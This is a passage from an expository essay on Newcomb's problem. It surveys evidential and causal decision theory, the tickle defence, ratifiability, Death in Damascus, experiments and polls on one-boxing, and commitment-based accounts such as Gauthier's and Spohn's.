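For a player who knows only the last column, the Predictor is 90 percent accurate as usual, and EDT recommends taking one box. But a player who notices a leaning towards one box can use the first column, where everyone finds the million. For this player, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. For a player who notices a leaning towards both boxes, the values are $0 and $1,000. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes to a player who notices either leaning.

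The obvious objection is that the Predictor may rely on signs that the agent can't observe, such as a pattern in a brain scan that corresponds to no feeling or thought. The agent's self-knowledge then removes only part of the connection between its choice and the box, and a very small remainder is enough to restore EDT's usual advice. Let a be the agent's credence in the million given one-boxing and everything it knows about itself, and let b be the same for two-boxing:

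V(one box) − V(two boxes) = $1,000,000(a − b) − $1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected value if the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. Suppose a player notices a leaning towards both boxes but still thinks the million is 15 percent likely if they take one box and 5 percent likely if they take both. The expected values are then $150,000 for one box and $51,000 for both. Neal's stipulation about what choosers know of themselves rules out such a noticed leaning, or "tickle", and he notes that Eells's assumptions violate the stipulation.

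This objection is strong for human choosers, who often don't know why they lean one way, but weaker for an ideal agent, whose beliefs, desires and theory completely determine its choice. A hidden sign could help predict that choice only by indicating something the agent already knows about itself.

But the defence has a problem with ideal agents, because it needs the 100 players who acted against their leanings to provide the comparison within each column. Ideal agents whose final beliefs and desires favour two boxes never take just one, so without those players the probability of the million given one-boxing is again 0/0. The problem is most serious for Jeffrey's version of the defence, in which the agent acts on its credences at the *end* of deliberation. It is less serious if the agent examines itself earlier, while it still thinks it might do either.

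Following Skyrms, Huttegger describes how deliberation might then proceed. The agent's credence about its choice affects its credence about what is in the box, which affects how good each act looks, and that changes its credence about its choice. Skyrms showed that this process, as Eells and Jeffrey picture it, doesn't reliably lead EDT and CDT to recommend the same act. Huttegger changes one of its assumptions, and the two theories then agree except when agents doubt that they will carry out what they decide.

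*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses Bas van Fraassen's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each prisoner may decide on one act and perform the other by mistake. The two prisoners' tendencies to slip are correlated. Since the slips don't come from beliefs and desires, a prisoner who knows their own mind perfectly can still learn something about the other prisoner from which act they themselves perform.

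The tickle defence lets evidential theorists avoid EDT's strange advice about smoking, but it also commits them to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and so giving up the million.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey also tried to reach two-boxing within EDT by allowing agents to choose only ratifiable acts. In his version, a ratifiable act must still have the highest evidential value once the agent supposes that it has decided on that act. He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it, since something might intervene between the two.

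Suppose that the Predictor forecasts decisions with 90 percent accuracy and can't foresee accidents. If the agent has decided on one box, its credence in the million is 0.9 whatever its hands then do:

V(one box | decided on one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

V(two boxes | decided on one box) = 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000

If the agent has decided on one box, taking both would still be better, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If the agent has decided on both boxes, its credence that the million is there is 0.1. Taking both is then worth $101,000 and taking one is worth $100,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Requiring a ratifiable choice makes EDT agree with CDT without any reference to causes.

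This result depends on how the Predictor treats accidents. Suppose instead that it predicts the agent's final act, including any slip, with 90 percent accuracy whatever the agent decided. For an agent that has decided on one box, one-boxing is then worth $900,000 and taking both by mistake is worth only $101,000. Only one-boxing is then ratifiable. Van Fraassen's correlated slips are the same problem for Jeffrey as for Eells. An ideal agent never slips, so it also has to evaluate an accident to which it gives no probability.

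In *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?*, Joyce (2007) discusses Jeffrey's later retreat from this approach. Jeffrey came to think that people who face Newcomb's problem have so much evidence about how their acts correlate with states of the world that they can't see themselves as choosing freely, and so aren't making a decision. Joyce replies, as he had to Levi, that a deliberating agent can create new evidence about its act by making up its mind, and that this evidence outweighs the old correlations.

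### Death in Damascus

Two-boxing remains the better act on the causal calculation however sure the agent becomes that he will two-box. No act is stable in this way in a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into the debate. A man meets Death in the market in Damascus, and Death tells him that he will come for him tomorrow. The man rides through the night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

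Say that Death has already chosen a town by predicting where the man will be, and that he is right 90 percent of the time. Survival is worth 100 units and death 0. If d is the man's credence that Death will be in Damascus, then:

U(stay in Damascus) = 100(1 − d)

U(ride to Aleppo) = 100d

If the man becomes sure that he will stay, d is 0.9, so staying is worth 10 and riding is worth 90. If this persuades him to ride, d falls to 0.1, so staying is worth 90 and riding is worth 10. Joyce (2009) notes in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that neither act is ratifiable on the causal calculation. However long the man reasons without error, each conclusion gives him a reason to abandon it.

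His wavering can still lead somewhere. Let x be his credence that he will stay, so that d = 0.1 + 0.8x. When x is one half, d is also one half and both towns look equally good. If the horse costs him 10 units, the balance shifts:

100(1 − d) = 100d − 10, so d = 0.55 and x = 0.5625

The man's deliberation settles when he is about 56 percent confident that he will stay, and each act then looks worth 45 units. Unlike the two-boxer, he can't use CDT without a credence about where Death is, and having that credence means having one about his own act. Rabinowicz cites this kind of instability as one reason for allowing credences about one's own acts. EDT gives a steadier answer. Staying is worth 10 and riding is worth 10 minus the price of the horse, so he should stay.

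On Joyce's view of foreseeable regret, the man may choose either town from this balanced state, while other philosophers conclude that both choices are irrational. But the balance is misleading, as it was for Chloe at the two doors, because if Death can foresee how the man will break the tie, the man has only a 10 percent chance of surviving in either town.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a gentler example. There are three boxes, and the contents of the red and green ones depend on a very reliable demon's forecast:

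| | Demon expected red | Demon expected green | Demon expected transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

An agent who thinks the three forecasts equally likely will prefer red, worth about £103. But green looks better as the agent becomes confident of taking red, and red looks better again as it leans towards green. If the demon never errs, the agent settles on two-thirds confidence in red and one-third in green, where both look worth £110, although red would in fact pay £120 and green £70. A less reflective agent who stopped at its first calculation would take red and get £120.

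### Gaifman's comparison with the Liar

Choices that undermine themselves resemble the Liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" is true if it is false and false if it is true. Gaifman (1999) describes a decision with the same structure in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*. Mr Z offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam may take one or both, and Z, whom he trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally.

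Taking one box looks irrational, since two boxes contain more money. But if Adam takes one box to earn the $100 bonus for acting irrationally, he is acting rationally and forfeits it. Taking both boxes then looks like the irrational act that would earn the bonus, but if he takes both for that reason, he is again acting rationally and forfeits it.

Gaifman argues that Adam should ignore the promise and take both boxes for $20. Adam can't use the promise as a reason, though it still makes sense to an onlooker, who could see Adam take one box on a whim and collect $110. Gaifman generalises this into an *acyclicity principle*, which says that an agent's reasons for choosing an act must not refer to the agent's own choosing of it. He makes an exception for choices meant to show something to someone else, such as meeting a friend at the airport as a sign of affection. The principle also implies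 Levi's and Spohn's ban on agents estimating how likely they are to choose an option.

Another of his examples is closer to Newcomb's problem because it includes a forecaster. Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80 percent of the time, and otherwise follows her heart. Cassandra, who has been right seven times out of eight, warns her not to lend money to a friend, but also predicts that she will lend it anyway. If Eve refuses, the second prediction fails and Cassandra's record drops to seven out of nine, or 78 percent. Eve then has no reason to heed the warning, and her heart favors lending. If she lends, the record rises to eight out of nine, and she should have heeded the warning. Gaifman says that Eve can't use her own choice to test the adviser who is guiding it, and that she should leave the second prediction out of her deliberation and refuse the loan.

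The principle works well when removing the loop leaves ordinary reasons in place. Adam, for example, still knows that $20 is more than $10. The principle helps much less in the Damascus case. If the man estimates where Death is without regard to where he will go, he stops wavering, but only by ignoring the link between his choice and Death's location, which is what makes Death dangerous.

Gaifman takes one box in Newcomb's problem, even though the choice can't affect the contents. He agrees that an agent who judges its choice to have no bearing on the contents must treat the two as independent, and so take both boxes. But he doubts that anyone could keep to this judgement after many rounds in which one-boxers found the money. He thinks our idea of causes conflicts here with our idea of ourselves as agents, and he favors the latter. He also predicts that if people actually played such a game,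 he and many others would soon switch to one-boxing, and suspects that Lewis would too. A causal theorist can reply that "bearing" no longer means influence here, and that Gaifman has allowed correlation to count because it pays.

### What an ordinary chooser never meets

An ordinary person seldom knows their own mind well enough to face the ideal agent's problems. They are never certain what they will do, so neither act has probability zero and EDT's formula always gives an answer. They also can't inspect everything the Predictor may have detected. Their choice therefore remains evidence about what is in the box, and the simple calculation that favours one-boxing still applies to them.

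Unstable decisions, by contrast, don't require complete self-knowledge. Anyone who trusts Death's record and notices themselves leaning towards Aleppo has a reason to reconsider. But people get tired, act on impulse or stop after one round of reasoning, so they still end up going to one of the cities. Someone who acts on impulse may even collect Mr Z's bonus, which a rational deliberator can't pursue.

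If the tickle defence succeeds, self-knowledge also costs the ideal agent money, even if the agent follows EDT. Once it has examined its beliefs and desires, its choice gives it no further evidence about the opaque box, so it takes both boxes and can expect only $1,000, just as a follower of CDT can.

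## What people actually choose

In studies since the 1970s, the share of people who take one box when they believe that someone or something has predicted their choice has ranged from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. If most people shared the instinct of the working parent on the game show, who picked one box without doing any sums, these studies should have found large and steady majorities for one box.

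### Letters and early experiments

The oldest figures come from Gardner's readers. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 652 of them sent in their opinion, and 483, or 74 percent, would take one box. The letter writers were a self-selected group who read a mathematics column, cared enough about the puzzle to write, and had just seen an argument for each side. Their answers show which argument they found more persuasive, and they might have chosen differently without hearing either.

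MacCrimmon and Larson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. With so few people, the true share of one-boxers could be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly everyone. The participants may also not have understood that their choice could not affect the forecast. For anyone who thought it could, taking one box would be the right choice under CDT.

Shafir and Tversky tried to remove this doubt in 1992. They told participants that a computer program had made the prediction from an existing database, which makes it implausible that a choice could affect the earlier prediction. Of 40 people, 26 (65 percent) still took one box. Shafir and Tversky thought nobody had grounds for doing so once backward causation was ruled out, and they attributed the result to *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as though they could influence something but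 would deny believing it. For example, a football fan may insist on wearing a lucky scarf while admitting that it doesn't affect the score.

The quasi-magical explanation favors one side of the philosophical dispute. A follower of EDT takes one box without magical belief, because that choice is good evidence about what the box contains. The 65 percent figure counts all one-boxers, so it measures quasi-magical thinking only if there is no other reason to take one box.

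### Two experiments with opposite results

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new online experiments with people living in the United States. Participants read a version of Joyce's bank-account story set on a game show. Refusing the host's thousand dollars corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it corresponds to two-boxing. The Predictor is a machine that has made 2 million predictions without an error.

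| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment website | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| People who took part | 343 | 320 |
| People excluded | 244 | 228 |
| People retained | 99 | 92 |
| How the machine predicts | Not explained | From information collected before the show |
| Questions about the winnings | Two | Four |
| One-boxers | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Two-boxers | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |

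The researchers had predicted a majority of one-boxers both times. The reversal is far too large to be chance, but they had changed three things at once, so its cause is unclear.

The second experiment added a sentence about how the machine works, which makes it harder to suppose that the machine sees the future. It also changed the questions that participants had to answer correctly to stay in the sample. In the first experiment, these covered only the two outcomes in which the machine is right, where a contestant who refuses the thousand dollars gets a million and one who takes it gets only the thousand. In the second, the researchers meant to cover all four outcomes, including those in which the machine is wrong, but their list repeats one outcome and omits the contestant who takes the thousand as predicted, presumably by mistake. The second experiment also recruited participants through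 a different website.

The researchers think the extra questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their program worked and still found that most people chose one box. They suggest that people tacitly follow a rule of thumb that treats a very strong correlation as a causal connection. Having to work out what happens when the machine is wrong reminds people that the money either is or isn't already in the account, which makes them less likely to follow the rule.

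This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causal belief from participants' choices and did not ask about it. The questions may also have influenced the choices more directly. The first experiment had participants compare a million dollars with a thousand, which is most of the argument for one-boxing. Once participants also consider the machine's errors, they can see that taking the thousand pays more whichever forecast the machine made, which is the argument from dominance. On this view, each set of questions led participants through one side's argument, so neither experiment recorded how people choose without prompting.

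Another reason for caution is that each experiment excluded more than 70% of its participants, for ignoring instructions, failing attention checks or answering a question about the stories wrongly. Some of those questions concerned an unrelated story about a pill, so the exclusion rate doesn't measure how many people misunderstood Newcomb's problem. But the results describe only an unusually careful minority, and the two experiments used different tests to select it. A better design would recruit people from one source, assign them randomly to the different versions and ask whether they thought their choice could affect the money.

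### What two-boxers would like to learn

Joyce's Rachel takes the thousand dollars but wishes she were the type who refuses, and having both attitudes is central to the causal theorist's account of the problem. Joyce calls an act's value as news its *auspiciousness* and its value as a means of bringing about outcomes its *efficacy*. He says people feel torn because taking the thousand has more efficacy but less auspiciousness than refusing it. A two-boxer who reasons like Rachel should therefore take the thousand and still hope to discover that they had refused it.

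The researchers tested whether ordinary two-boxers think this way. Once they had chosen, participants imagined waking up after a hard night out with no memory of their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made.

| | Would prefer to learn they one-boxed | Would prefer to learn they two-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers, first experiment | 76 | 8 |
| Two-boxers, first experiment | 6 | 9 |
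| One-boxers, second experiment | 30 | 1 |
| Two-boxers, second experiment | 5 | 56 |

Only 11 of the 76 two-boxers gave Rachel's answer. The others preferred to learn that they had taken the thousand, even though the machine had never been wrong and taking the thousand almost certainly meant they would not get the million. Most of the two-boxers had made the choice that causal theorists recommend without using the distinction that causal theorists use to defend it.

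Other explanations are less damaging. The question came straight after the choice, so some people may have repeated their answer to be consistent. Others may have thought they were being asked which decision they would be proud of. Some may not have believed that the machine could predict their choice, in which case learning that they took the thousand would be good news. Whatever the explanation, the two-boxing majority in the second experiment is only weak evidence that ordinary people reason as CDT recommends.

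The researchers also tested a more speculative idea, that two-boxers are more prone to *future bias*. Many people have this bias, preferring their pleasures to lie in the future and their pains in the past, even when the amounts are equal. Two-boxers might be expected to show it more often because they set aside the contents of the box as already settled. The experiments didn't support this. In the first, 40 percent of two-boxers and 36 percent of one-boxers were future-biased, and in the second, 38 and 42 percent were.

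### A prediction that nobody made

These participants all played for imaginary money. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 people, and in three of them the choices earned real money. Box A always held $1, and Box B held $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Some read that an AI system had predicted their choice and that Box B held $3 only if it had predicted they would take only that box. For others, a random device determined what Box B held. Both groups read that nothing they did could now change what was in the box.

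In the first study, participants in the AI group saw a picture of a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, while the control group saw a picker wheel. The second study compared an AI with a random generator. Some participants first chatted briefly with a chatbot. It asked about an expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, described their personality, and hinted that it knew what they would do next. The third study used hypothetical situations and paid participants a fixed amount.

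| Share choosing one box | No predictor | AI predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Study 2, without interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Study 2, with interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| Study 3, imagined situations | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Pooling the first two studies, Naito and Shirado found that the odds of one-boxing were 3.39 times as high when people thought an AI had predicted their choice (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Talking with the chatbot made no detectable difference, so mentioning an AI was enough to produce the effect.

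The AI systems had not predicted anything. In the first study, for instance, Naito and Shirado set the supposed prediction to one-boxing for everybody. Box B therefore always held $3, so one-boxers left with $3 and two-boxers with $4. One-boxers earn more in Newcomb's problem because the predictions match the choices. Here the supposed prediction was fixed, so each one-boxer gave up a dollar. Naito and Shirado put the loss at 10.7 to 42.9 percent of what the participants would have earned by all taking both boxes. The range is wide because the lost dollar is a quarter of the $4 available if the machine always predicts one-boxing, but all of the $1 available if it always predicts two-boxing.

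A participant who believed in the AI could not have known this, so the loss doesn't show that they reasoned badly. What they believed about its accuracy is more revealing. Naito and Shirado had told them nothing about its record. After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants in the second study estimated how often the AI would be right about them, and the averages were about 62 percent without the conversation and 63 percent with it. With these smaller prizes, an accuracy of *x* makes one-boxing better on the evidential calculation only if:

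3x > 3(1 − x) + 1, so x > 2/3

If the AI is 62 percent accurate, as participants believed on average, taking one box is worth $1.86 and taking both is worth $2.14. EDT, like CDT, therefore implies that somebody with the average belief should take both boxes. Some one-boxers presumably trusted the AI more than that, but as a group they gave its accuracy similar ratings to the two-boxers. Naito and Shirado infer that one-boxers, unlike two-boxers, treat their choice as a sign of what they were always going to do. Their statistical model, which mixes causal and evidential reasoning, fits the choices only slightly better than a purely evidential one.

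Participants' explanations are mixed. One wrote that the only way to get the most money from an accurate AI was to suppress the desire for security and commit to Box B, which is clearly evidential reasoning. But several one-boxers said they expected the AI to predict that they would take the safer option, both boxes, so they did the opposite. That prediction would have left Box B empty, so they should have expected nothing from taking it alone, and no decision theory recommends that choice. No theory gives a reason to take only one box when a random device has filled it either, yet 26 percent did so in the first study and 15 percent in the second. Some one-boxing in any experiment is probably due to confusion or carelessness, and researchers can't tell how much without a control group.

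The third study presented the problem in three everyday situations. In one, a job applicant has interviewed with a company that makes offers only to people it expects not to pursue interviews elsewhere. The company has decided but not announced its decision, and another attractive company now invites the applicant to an interview. Declining corresponds to one-boxing. Across the three situations, people made the one-boxing choice in 36.6 percent of cases when a human expert had made the prediction and in 26.7 percent when an AI had. People's willingness to defer to predictors is therefore not limited to AI predictors. Some participants said they disliked the use of AI for such decisions, which may explain part of the gap.

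In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and got feedback after each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them, and the share of one-boxers in that group stayed about the same. It always predicted two-boxing for the others, so anyone who took one box got nothing and saw that the AI had been wrong. One-boxing became less common in this group, but 30.6 percent still took one box in the last round, twice the share in the random groups of the second study. As more people took both boxes, the AI's apparent accuracy over the whole study rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although its predictions never changed.

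Gaifman expected people who played Newcomb's game repeatedly to switch to one box soon. This study can't test that, because Gaifman's players would see one-boxers winning. It does suggest that people adjust to what pays, though slowly.

### Philosophers, students and internet polls

Philosophers, who have had more time to think about the problem, are also divided. In PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* from 2009, 292 of 931 philosophy faculty members accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, and 198 accepted or leaned towards taking one. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* compares this split to the one Nozick noticed among his friends and students. Two boxes led again in a larger survey in 2020, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

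The lead is much larger among specialists in decision theory. The 2020 figures for them below come from a post called *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, whose author thinks the specialists are badly wrong. The 2009 figures, along with those for philosophy undergraduates and for users of the forum LessWrong, come from another post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*

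| Group | People | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% |
| LessWrong users, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% |

The rest gave some other answer or none. The apparent growth of both camps between the surveys is partly due to how respondents were counted. The 2020 percentages leave out 714 respondents, two fifths of the total, who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it, whereas the 2009 percentages include such people. The later survey also covered many more departments. Among philosophers who picked a side, about 60 percent chose two boxes in 2009 and 56 percent in 2020.

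The undergraduates who had an opinion split almost evenly, 40 to 35, while specialists favoured two boxes by more than two to one in 2009 and more than three to one in 2020. Studying decision theory may persuade people to take both boxes. People who already find the causal argument convincing may also be more likely to become decision theorists, or to be hired as decision theorists. The surveys can't separate these explanations, and the specialist samples are small.

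On LessWrong, nine in ten of those who picked a side took one box. Yudkowsky had argued forcefully there for one-boxing, and nearly everything on the forum about decision theory argued for that answer or assumed it, according to the post that reports the figures. In a separate poll of the forum's users, 77 percent were at least 80 percent confident in one-boxing, and most were at least 99 percent confident. Decision theorists read a different literature and mostly favor taking both boxes, so the majority view in each group matches what its members are likely to have read.

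Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* reports that professional philosophers tend to take two boxes and most other groups tend to take one, by roughly similar margins. The polls with the most respondents came closest to an even split. Several of the most lopsided polls seem to have drawn on people much like LessWrong's users. These results fit Nozick's early impression better than the letters to Gardner do, and they give little support to the idea that the public overwhelmingly takes one box.

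### Why people choose as they do

Few one-boxers seem to be following EDT, which is a reason not to credit them with a practical wisdom that decision theorists have lost. They would get rich if a reliable Predictor existed, and they don't treat every unknown box alike, since far fewer of Naito and Shirado's participants gave up the dollar for a random device than for an AI. But Schwarz found that many one-boxers in an undergraduate class would also leave the thousand dollars behind if both boxes were transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They defended one-boxing by appealing to the value of committing oneself to it. People also tend to reject EDT's advice in the medical cases, which have the same structure. One commenter on the post about LessWrong's users refused to risk a million dollars on arguments about a problem they found too boring to follow, which may be prudent when the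 stakes are a million against a thousand but doesn't show any insight into the problem.

The suggestion that people mistake correlation for cause has better support. Two participants in the third of Naito and Shirado's studies seemed to make this mistake, even though they had read that nothing they did could change the outcome. One turned down the second interview because "I wouldn't want to jeopardize getting an offer", although the company had already decided. The other, choosing between freelance jobs, wrote that "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both", as if the screening were still to come.

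Believing that the choice might affect the boxes' contents is not always a mistake, however. With a million dollars at stake, about a one-in-a-thousand chance that it does is enough for CDT to recommend taking one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites an argument by the philosopher Dilip Ninan that anyone facing the boxes should give this possibility at least a little weight. The researchers likewise conclude from their results that people who seem to choose wrongly by CDT's standard may be choosing rightly for the situation they think they are in.

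Small doubts can't explain the choices made for real money, though. If *q* is a participant's credence that Box B holds $3 only if they take it alone, CDT recommends one-boxing only when 3*q* > 1, or *q* is more than one third. More than 40 percent of the participants who faced an AI took one box. Many of them may have seriously doubted a plain instruction, or acted as if their choice had an influence that they didn't really believe in, as Shafir and Tversky supposed. They may also have been trying to guess the AI's prediction and lost track of which box that prediction made worth taking.

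The strongest evidence is for the effect of presentation. A new sentence, two more questions and a different website were enough to turn a large majority for one box into a large majority for both. One commenter on the collected polls said that their own answer depended on the wording, as did the answers of most people they had asked. People may still have reasons for their answers. When a description dwells on the Predictor's successes, readers are drawn to compare a million with a thousand, but when it spells out the failures, the extra thousand is hard to ignore. Philosophers are divided over the same two comparisons, and someone new to the problem may well settle on whichever comes to mind first. If so, presentation and mistaken ideas about causes can both affect the choice, since people can more easily imagine influencing what is in the box when the description leaves the Predictor's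 methods mysterious.

Ordinary people therefore don't choose alike. In the first three of Naito and Shirado's studies, most people took both boxes however the AI was presented, but the two game-show experiments, with a million dollars at stake, produced opposite majorities. It's harder to say whether people choose easily. Nozick's friends found the answer obvious, and LessWrong's users were nearly certain of it, but about two thirds of the philosophy undergraduates surveyed in 2009 picked neither side. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, researchers tracked participants' mouse movements while they read about the task and made their choice. From these movements they could predict 73 percent of the decisions in advance, and they saw signs that participants wavered before choosing.

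## Theories on which the ideal agent takes one box

Few of the one-boxers in those studies seem to have been following a theory. EDT would justify their choice, but an agent who followed it would also give up harmless pleasures and pay to avoid information. Several philosophers have therefore tried to describe an ideal agent who wins the million and still smokes when smoking does no harm. Most start from something causal theorists already accept.

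### Binding oneself before the prediction

Suppose an agent hears about the game a day before the Predictor examines it, and can hire a guard who will stop it from taking the visible $1,000. Hiring the guard affects what the Predictor will find, so CDT counts the likely forecast among the consequences. With a Predictor that is right 99 percent of the time:

U(hire the guard) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

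U(stay free) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The second line assumes that the agent will take both boxes if it is free to, as a follower of CDT will. Such an agent would pay up to $979,000 for the guard. Once the Predictor has filled the boxes, the guard can only cost the agent $1,000, and it would pay up to that much to get rid of him.

Yudkowsky points out in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that a program that followed CDT and could rewrite its own code would turn itself into a one-boxer if it expected to face Newcomb's problem.

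Merely deciding in advance to take one box doesn't have the same effect. A follower of CDT who decides this the night before will recalculate in front of the boxes and take both, and a good Predictor will foresee this. In the usual story the agent can't decide in advance anyway, because it first hears of the Predictor when the boxes are already in front of it.

### The toxin puzzle

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) retells a 1983 puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka that separates the reasons for intending something from the reasons for doing it. One evening a scientist offers a person $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery and no lasting harm. At midnight a brain-reading machine checks for the intention, and the payment depends only on that reading, not on whether the person later drinks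 the toxin.

Most people would gladly be ill for an afternoon for $10,000, so the person has an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. But at noon they will have no reason to drink it, since the machine has already checked for the intention. They know this in advance, and it is hard to intend something while expecting to have no reason to do it. A rational person therefore seems unable to earn the money. Leaving the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem corresponds to drinking the toxin, because in both cases the benefit comes from having been the kind of person who would do it.

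In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), as MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, David Gauthier considers situations in which an agent benefits from intending an act but not from performing it. Gauthier thinks the intention is rational because it benefits the agent, and he infers that acting on it is rational too. On this view, a country whose best protection is its threat of retaliation should retaliate if the threat fails, and somebody offered Kavka's bargain should drink the toxin.

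The inference from a rational intention to a rational act is open to doubt. Suppose somebody pays a fortune to anyone who takes a pill that makes them afraid of spoons. Taking the pill may well be rational, but running away from spoons afterwards isn't. Gauthier later narrowed his claim. According to Greene, by 1993 Gauthier held that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The toxin drinker passes this test because an afternoon of illness is outweighed by the $10,000 gained. The country whose threat has failed doesn't pass, because retaliating would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat.

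Greene also points out that Gauthier's original proposal has to specify when the agent evaluates its plan. Taking one box is the best plan if the agent evaluates it before the prediction, but taking both is best afterwards. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" evaluates the plan when it makes a resolution, which it then keeps. This agent wins the million if it hears about the game early enough to resolve to take one box before the prediction. If it first hears of the Predictor when the boxes are in front of it, it has made no resolution and takes both.

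On Christopher Meacham's theory, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never had the chance to bind itself. It picks one strategy for every possible decision, using the credences it would have had before seeing any evidence. Greene objects that if the agent evaluates strategies as EDT does, it will give up smoking even when smoking is harmless. If it evaluates them as CDT does, it needs to know whether the prediction has already been made, but an agent without any evidence doesn't know the date. If its credence that the prediction is still to come is below about 0.001, its best strategy is to take both boxes.

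### A decision that begins before the act

Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he came to find the complaint that the Predictor rewards irrationality somewhat self-pitying. He kept causal decision theory but changed the causal diagram. The usual diagram shows no causes of the act, because the agent is about to determine it. Spohn adds the decision as a cause of the act, and by "decision" he means the agent's whole state of beliefs, desires and intentions.

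There are two ways to connect the decision to the forecast. In Eells's version, which underlies the tickle defence, some earlier factor causes both the decision and the forecast, and an agent that knows its own mind should take both boxes. In Spohn's version, the decision itself causes both the act and the forecast. Deciding to take one box then helps to put the million there, so CDT recommends it. If one removes the decision from Spohn's diagram, an arrow from the act to the forecast replaces it. This "shadow arrow", as Spohn calls it, represents the common cause that the simpler diagram leaves out, not an influence on the past.

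Spohn illustrates this with a variant of Fisher's smoking story. Suppose the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route that doesn't involve smoke. A rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem resembles this variant rather than Fisher's original. His agent avoids EDT's mistake about the gene because it takes a correlation into account only when its own decision produces it.

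For this to work, the agent must have decided before the Predictor examined it. That is plausible in the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for a decision by midnight and Spohn counts refusing to reconsider as part of being decided. In Newcomb's problem, people seem to start deliberating only when they see the boxes. Spohn replies that they may discover by deliberating that they were committed to one box all along, just as people who have never thought about it turn out to believe that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The weakness is serious, because Eells's diagram applies to an agent that finds no such commitment and decides in front of the boxes, and on that diagram the agent should take both. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the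 causal model.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair the weak point. They wrote the game-show scene with the working parent and the philosophy student, and side with the parent. They think it is artificial to place the decision at any one moment. On their view, a choice is a process that begins no later than the interview with the oracle and ends when the player takes the boxes, and the player's rationality unifies it.

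They compare the problem to a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through. It can't affect the ball, which has already left the club, but a swing that is going to end badly will also strike the ball badly. They imagine a golfer with a sore shoulder who reasons that once she has hit the ball, following through can only hurt her, whether the shot was good or bad. She plans to stop her swing as soon as the ball is gone, and she hits one bad shot after another. In their view, a player who hopes to look like a one-boxer in the interview and then take both boxes makes the same mistake.

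They therefore reject the two-boxer's claim that somebody who won $1,000,000 would have won $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. They argue that she would have taken both only if her earlier state of mind had been different, and then the oracle would probably have noticed and left out the $1,000,000. But if a player falls ill just before the show and a friend whom the oracle never interviewed takes her place, they accept the two-boxer's reasoning and say the friend should take both boxes.

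The main weakness of the golf analogy is that the sore golfer fails because a body can't swing properly and then stop at once, whereas nothing similar prevents a lifelong one-boxer from picking up the second box. Viger and colleagues reply that switching would be irrational because it would clash with the player's own psychology. But a lifelong two-boxer, whose beliefs and habits all favour taking both boxes, is just as coherent. To show that this person chooses badly, they must also claim that the rational choice is whatever reliably brings in the most money, which causal theorists deny.

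They also offer a variant in which lifting the lid of the $1,000 box has a 99 percent chance of opening a trap door that drops the million out of reach. They expect few two-boxers to lift the lid, and they think Newcomb's problem is closer to this game than two-boxers realise. But CDT also recommends leaving the lid alone, because lifting it would cause the loss of the million, whereas taking the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem would not.

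### Functional decision theory

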